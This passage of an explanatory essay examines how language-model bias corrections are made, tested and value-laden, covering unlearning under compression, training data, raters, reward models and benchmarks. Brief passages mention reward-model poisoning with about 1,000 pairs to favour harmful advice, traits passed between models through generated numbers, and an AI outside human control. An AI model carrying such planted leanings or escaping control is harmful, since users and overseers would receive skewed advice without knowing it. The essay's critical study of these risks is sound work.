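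Compression doesn't always undo a correction. The knowledge-removal method in *KUDA* (2026) still worked after the model's weights were rounded to 8 or 4 bits. Larger changes to the weights survive rounding better, but they can do more harm to the model's other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on selected parts of a model, the knowledge mostly stayed removed after compression, but one version's score on a test of factual questions fell from 6.7 to zero.

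*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes LoRA as a remedy. LoRA also allows a developer to compress only the original matrix W and keep the small matrices B and A separate at 16 bits, so the correction is not rounded. The model then runs slightly slower than if BA had been added to W. The model still needs testing, because the correction was trained with a slightly different W.

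### Testing the version people use

Perplexity ran a large test in several languages, but on a different version of the model from the compressed one its service used. Running the same test on the compressed version would probably have revealed the refusals before any customer saw them.

The engineer whose training reduced her model's error on timber beams from 20 to 5 per cent should therefore measure the error again after the last round of training and after compression, using the same held-out questions. If the error is 5 per cent before compression and 17 per cent after, she needs a different way to compress the model. If it was already 17 per cent before compression, the later training caused the increase. Keeping a copy of the model from each stage makes it easy to check where the error rose.

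The final test should also use the same website or programming interface as customers, because a service can add its own instructions or filters. Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 prompts when they ran it themselves, while its official web chat was much stricter. A company hosting a model may also replace or compress it without telling customers, so anyone relying on a correction in a hosted model should repeat the test regularly.

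## Whose values does a correction bring in?

To correct a model, people have to decide which bias to correct, what text to train on, whose judgements to learn from and how to score the result. These choices largely determine how the corrected model answers questions that have no agreed answer. They have limited influence when a formula gives the right answer, as it does for timber beams, because anyone can recompute it and catch a mistake.

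In 2021, OpenAI researchers Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison published a method for fine-tuning language models on what they openly called "values-targeted datasets". *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method improved models' adherence to human values and made them less toxic without harming their performance. But somebody had to choose which values the datasets would target. Later projects describe much the same procedure with words like "correction" and "unbiased", which makes that choice easier to overlook.

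### Choosing which tilt to correct

Trent Northen, the lead author of the engineering study, founded Bioaligned Labs, the non-profit that paid for it. Northen and Wang disclose this in their paper. They also write that their method could help develop models that "favor bio-based approaches". They want such models for safety reasons. In *a plan b for ai safety*, Northen argues that a powerful AI system outside human control might still preserve living things if it saw them as a useful source of ideas. He admits that such a system might also be more inclined to exploit them, but thinks this would probably be better than indifference.

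This aim explains some decisions that would be odd if the only goal were balance. Northen and Wang trained the two downloadable models that leaned furthest towards synthetic solutions. They did not try to lower the score of another downloadable model, Mistral 7B, which at +0.059 was outside their neutral range on the biological side and about as far from zero as Qwen was after its training. Their motive does not make the shift they measured in Llama any less real, but it affects when to stop training. Someone who shares Northen's aim has a reason to continue past zero, where someone who only wanted to remove a bias would stop.

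Perplexity made a similar choice of direction with R1 1776, its retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, which is named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity says the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". But the training covered only topics censored in China, not subjects on which American models might be evasive, so even a complete success would have removed only one kind of bias.

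### Choosing the training text

Perplexity found it hard to get accurate, well-reasoned answers to the censored questions, and The Decoder reports that the company has not disclosed exactly where its answers came from. This lack of disclosure matters most for topics without a reference standard, such as Taiwan's status, because the choice of source largely determines which position the model learns.

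The animal-welfare documents influenced the model less obviously. Brazilek and Tidmarsh linked compassion with good results by repeating the same phrases across many subjects and attributing the findings to respected institutions. They found these appeals to authority especially effective. The same template could as easily link a particular drug or investment strategy with good results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh warn that techniques for instilling desirable values can also instil undesirable ones.

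Training text can also carry values that nobody chose. The two sets of tuning examples gave models different positions on immigration, and the examples differed in the same way. Bhatia and colleagues sorted the examples on controversial topics and found that 72.3 per cent were neutral in WildChat, the set of real conversations, while 67 per cent were supportive in Alpaca, which a language model wrote. One model trained on WildChat came close to its peak neutrality on immigration within the first 9 per cent of training.

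Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI chatbot in those conversations. If so, a developer who trains on WildChat adopts some of OpenAI's policy on controversial subjects, probably without considering it.

### Choosing the raters

Raters have little opportunity to express their values in the common preference datasets, even though preference feedback might seem to be the main way for those values to enter a model.

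For *Value Imprint*, five researchers labelled 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's preference data with one of seven values, such as "wisdom and knowledge" or "civility and tolerance". Information seeking accounted for 37 per cent, wisdom and knowledge for 31 per cent, and justice and the rights of people and animals for only 3 per cent. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole dataset. It assigned each value to almost the same share of preferred and rejected answers, with justice and rights, for example, making up 1.76 per cent of both.

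Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will be poorly prepared for questions about justice. But their labels mostly describe what users asked about. One example labeled "wisdom and knowledge" is a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel, and choosing between two answers to it reveals little about a rater's values. The preferred and rejected answers also match partly because the two versions of a conversation in this dataset are usually identical up to the final reply, and the classifier read only the first 128 tokens.

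Bhatia and colleagues found that the usual preference data rarely shifts models' positions. This is better evidence because they compared the positions that the answers took. But there were exceptions. On climate change, DPO raised the share of supportive answers by just 1 percentage point, while two other methods raised it by 20 and 27 points, more than SFT on Alpaca had shifted positions on immigration.

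To test preference training with clearer contrasts, the researchers had a language model write two opposed answers to each of 9,453 prompts. When the labels favoured the answers supporting immigration, DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points. When the labels favoured the opposing answers, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model hardly changed its position in either case, probably because this method penalises departures from the starting model.

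A panel's values matter most when the answers it compares express different values. Suppose three economists judge two answers that both recommend a higher minimum wage. Their views on the minimum wage will hardly affect the training, because either choice rewards the same recommendation. If one answer recommends a higher minimum wage and the other opposes it, the economists' political views could determine which position the model learns.

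Raters might also pass on traits unrelated to the answers they compare. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pick up another model's preference for owls by training only on numbers that the other model had generated. Human raters have less opportunity to pass on traits this way, because they only choose between existing answers.

A small experiment tested for such an effect with human raters. Researchers used DPO to train four copies of a half-billion-parameter model, each on about 600 preferences from one country: the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. The preferences came from everyday conversations with no political content. No copy matched its own country's answers to opinion surveys reliably better than it matched other countries'. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, so the original model's leaning seems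 to have outweighed the raters' influence. With such a small model and so few preferences, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Values the reward model already has

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and it can inherit that model's values before it learns from any rater. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

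The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The difference was moderate. On average, the top ten words in the Gemma-based models included 5 about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 in the Llama-based models. Two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but when they scored answers for the greatest thing ever, one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the other to versions of "Freedom".

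To trace the difference to its origin, the researchers compared the underlying language models directly. For each possible answer, they calculated

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the answer and q is the probability that Llama does. The second part comes from the same mathematics as DPO. It treats Llama as if it were Gemma after further training, and works out which answers that training would have had to reward. The first part stops very rare words from dominating. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 5 per cent and Llama gives it 50 per cent, the score is 0.63. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1 per cent, the ratio is the same but the score is only 0.001.

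In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, with sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The same contrast between achievement and relationships appeared in the base versions of the two small models, so at least part of it existed before any post-training.

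Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more largely removed it, but did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. Few expert panels could supply that much data. The large clinician study by Elhassan and colleagues had only about a quarter as many comparisons.

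But these were general-purpose pairs, and few of them probably had much to do with freedom or love. Far fewer pairs can be enough when they target a particular preference. Puri and Prakash needed only 1,000 to make reward models favour harmful advice. An expert panel could therefore probably override an inherited leaning it knew about and targeted, but leanings that nobody thought to test would probably remain. It is also unclear how much such leanings matter in practice, because a preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on how a reward model scores a treatment plan.

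### Choosing the yardstick

The test used to judge a correction defines what counts as an improvement. Brazilek and Tidmarsh developed both the animal-welfare test and the training documents, working on them alongside each other. They sensibly chose questions that would require a model to apply what it had learned to new situations. But a team that revises its questions while watching its own results may unintentionally keep the ones that suit its method.

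The marking criteria also reflect a moral position. One penalises an answer for suggesting that some animals deserve less care because of their species or the way people typically use them. Another rewards an answer for mentioning large-scale harm to animals when the user hasn't raised the subject. A livestock vet could reject both criteria without making a factual mistake. The document-trained model's score of 77 per cent is therefore best read as a measure of agreement with a particular view of animals.

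The choice of marker may matter too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, both wrote the training documents and marked the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also had other models write documents from the same template. Training on documents by Grok-4-Fast gave a score of 37.3 per cent, and training on those by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 38.4 per cent, compared with 46.7 per cent for Gemini's. The researchers suggest that Gemini produced better training material, but it may also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own writing. A different marker could have helped separate these explanations, as could repeated runs, since each score comes from a single training run.

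The engineering test has a similar problem, because its highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.5, helped write it. Claude was also the most consistent of the ten models across prompts, perhaps either because it has a stable preference for biology or because the prompts happened to suit it. Northen and Wang published the prompts, training text and code, so anyone who suspects bias can rewrite the prompts and run the test again.

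A formula limits this kind of influence but does not remove it. In the experiment on share returns, nobody could choose the actual returns, but Gao and colleagues decided to focus on extrapolation, a measure that could not show that the corrected model was too optimistic.

### What is an expert panel for?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement by applying it to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what some group believes. Or they can hold authority, meaning their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

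OpenAI was unusually frank about using raters as an extension of its researchers. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference feedback, states that "we are aligning to our preferences". OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. In the same year, Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classifies this as using raters for evidence.

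The role determines how to choose experts, what to ask them and how to interpret their disagreements. The table applies Coyne's distinctions to a panel judging a mental health chatbot.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Psychiatrists who can apply the developer's policy | Which answer fits the policy better? | As a mistake the developer can overrule |
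| Evidence about a fact | Those with the most relevant knowledge | Which answer makes the user more likely to seek help? | As a sign that the evidence is weak |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample of psychiatrists | Which answer would most psychiatrists prefer? | As part of the finding, reported in percentages |
| Authority | A representative sample of those affected | How should the chatbot respond? | As a dispute to settle fairly, perhaps by majority vote |

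The same ratings can therefore be good or bad depending on their purpose. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed very little, which is worrying if their ratings are meant to establish a fact but useful information if the aim is to learn what psychiatrists think. Such a panel is hardest to justify as an authority. Coyne argues that raters can acquire authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Developers choose specialists for their knowledge, so a specialist panel is normally neither random nor representative.

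Coyne recommends splitting a broad judgement into parts and giving each part the role that suits it, which would have helped the psychiatrists. Expert B rejected cold answers partly because they might make users close the chat, and a trial could test that. Expert C wanted the chatbot to remind users that it isn't a professional. A trial could measure whether the reminder changes what users do, but it couldn't settle whether honesty about the chatbot's limits is worth it if the reminder drives some users away. Patients have at least as strong a claim as psychiatrists to a say in that.

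The engineering question also has a factual part and a value part. Engineers can provide evidence about whether bagworm silk is likely to yield a better material than computer simulation, because that is a forecast, even if a difficult one. Their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide whether a model should favour biology to protect living systems.

Problems arise when a developer mixes the roles. If it selects experts who agree with it and overrules them on difficult cases, it is using them as an extension of its own judgement. If it then advertises the chatbot as approved by independent experts, it shifts some of the responsibility to people who had little control. Coyne warns of this danger in general terms. Perplexity's use of the word "unbiased" raises a milder version of this concern. The company chose the topics, collected the answers and built the test, which in Coyne's terms is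 mostly extension. The word suggests a standard independent of the company, but such a standard exists for only some of the topics.

Coyne's scheme separates the parts of a judgement, but someone still has to decide how much each part counts. Coyne replies that this decision can also be treated as a matter of extension, evidence or authority. That is true, but someone must then choose among the three, and in practice it will usually be the developer. It is also debatable whether a random sample of raters can gain authority over millions of users who had no part in appointing them.

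### Is an uncorrected model any more neutral?

One reply to these concerns is that leaving a model alone also keeps someone's values, and the evidence supports it. Llama and Gemma favour different things before any specialist corrects them, and ordinary tuning sets push models towards neutral or supportive positions that their users never chose. DeepSeek-R1 is an even clearer case. Perplexity would have taken a side even by doing nothing, because that would have preserved the Chinese government's position on censored topics.

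This refutes the argument that any correction imposes values on a neutral model, but it doesn't justify a particular correction. If the original model undervalues biology, a corrected one may overvalue it. We can't tell which is closer to the truth just from knowing that both have a leaning.

The values a model picks up in pretraining come from a vast number of writers, filtered by the developer's choice of text, and nobody fully knows what those values are. A correction may reflect the views of two or three people, which is a reason to be more suspicious of it. But if those people state their aim and publish their data, the correction is easier to challenge than a leaning inherited from pretraining. A user can also remove the correction if they used LoRA and kept it separate from the original weights.

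The reply that the old model was biased too is stronger when there is a reference standard. If a model over-extrapolates, leaving it alone means keeping a known error, and the values of whoever corrects it hardly matter as long as the forecasts improve. When no standard exists, the choice is between two leanings, and the person proposing the change should have to explain why the new one is better, not just point out that the old model was biased.

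### Safeguards

Some safeguards are already in use. Northen and Wang declared their interests and released their materials. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also released theirs, and they used documents on urban density, which they chose as a politically similar subject, for comparison. This helps to show that the animal content itself had an effect. In the economics study, two professors checked a sample of the labels. Obi and colleagues showed that a classifier can audit a large preference dataset at reasonable cost. In a human check of 500 of its labels, 84 per cent were right, though you can't tell which side a dataset's raters took just from knowing which subjects appear in it.

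Researchers have also tried to change who decides which values to use. In Collective Constitutional AI, outsiders to the company, chosen to be representative, write the principles, and a language model applies them when judging answers. Jury learning, introduced in 2022, models each rater separately and lets the user decide which groups count and in what proportions. This makes the choice of raters visible, but someone still has to make it. Both methods were designed for general questions, such as which comments are toxic, and none of the specialist corrections described so far used either method.

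Other safeguards are still proposals. Northen and Wang suggest that a wider community should write future prompts, with help from several families of models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh call for audits of training data, disclosure of deliberate attempts to shape a model's values, and a process that gives different groups a say in which values to encode. Coyne's approach of treating each kind of judgement separately is also largely untested, and it would take more resources than a single round of feedback.

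An easier precaution would be to let people who disagree with the aim write or mark part of the test. Polymer chemists could write half of the engineering prompts, and livestock vets could join welfare campaigners in marking the answers about animals. If Llama's shift appeared only on prompts written by biology enthusiasts, or if the vets saw no improvement where the campaigners saw a large one, readers would know that the result depended on who wrote or marked the test.
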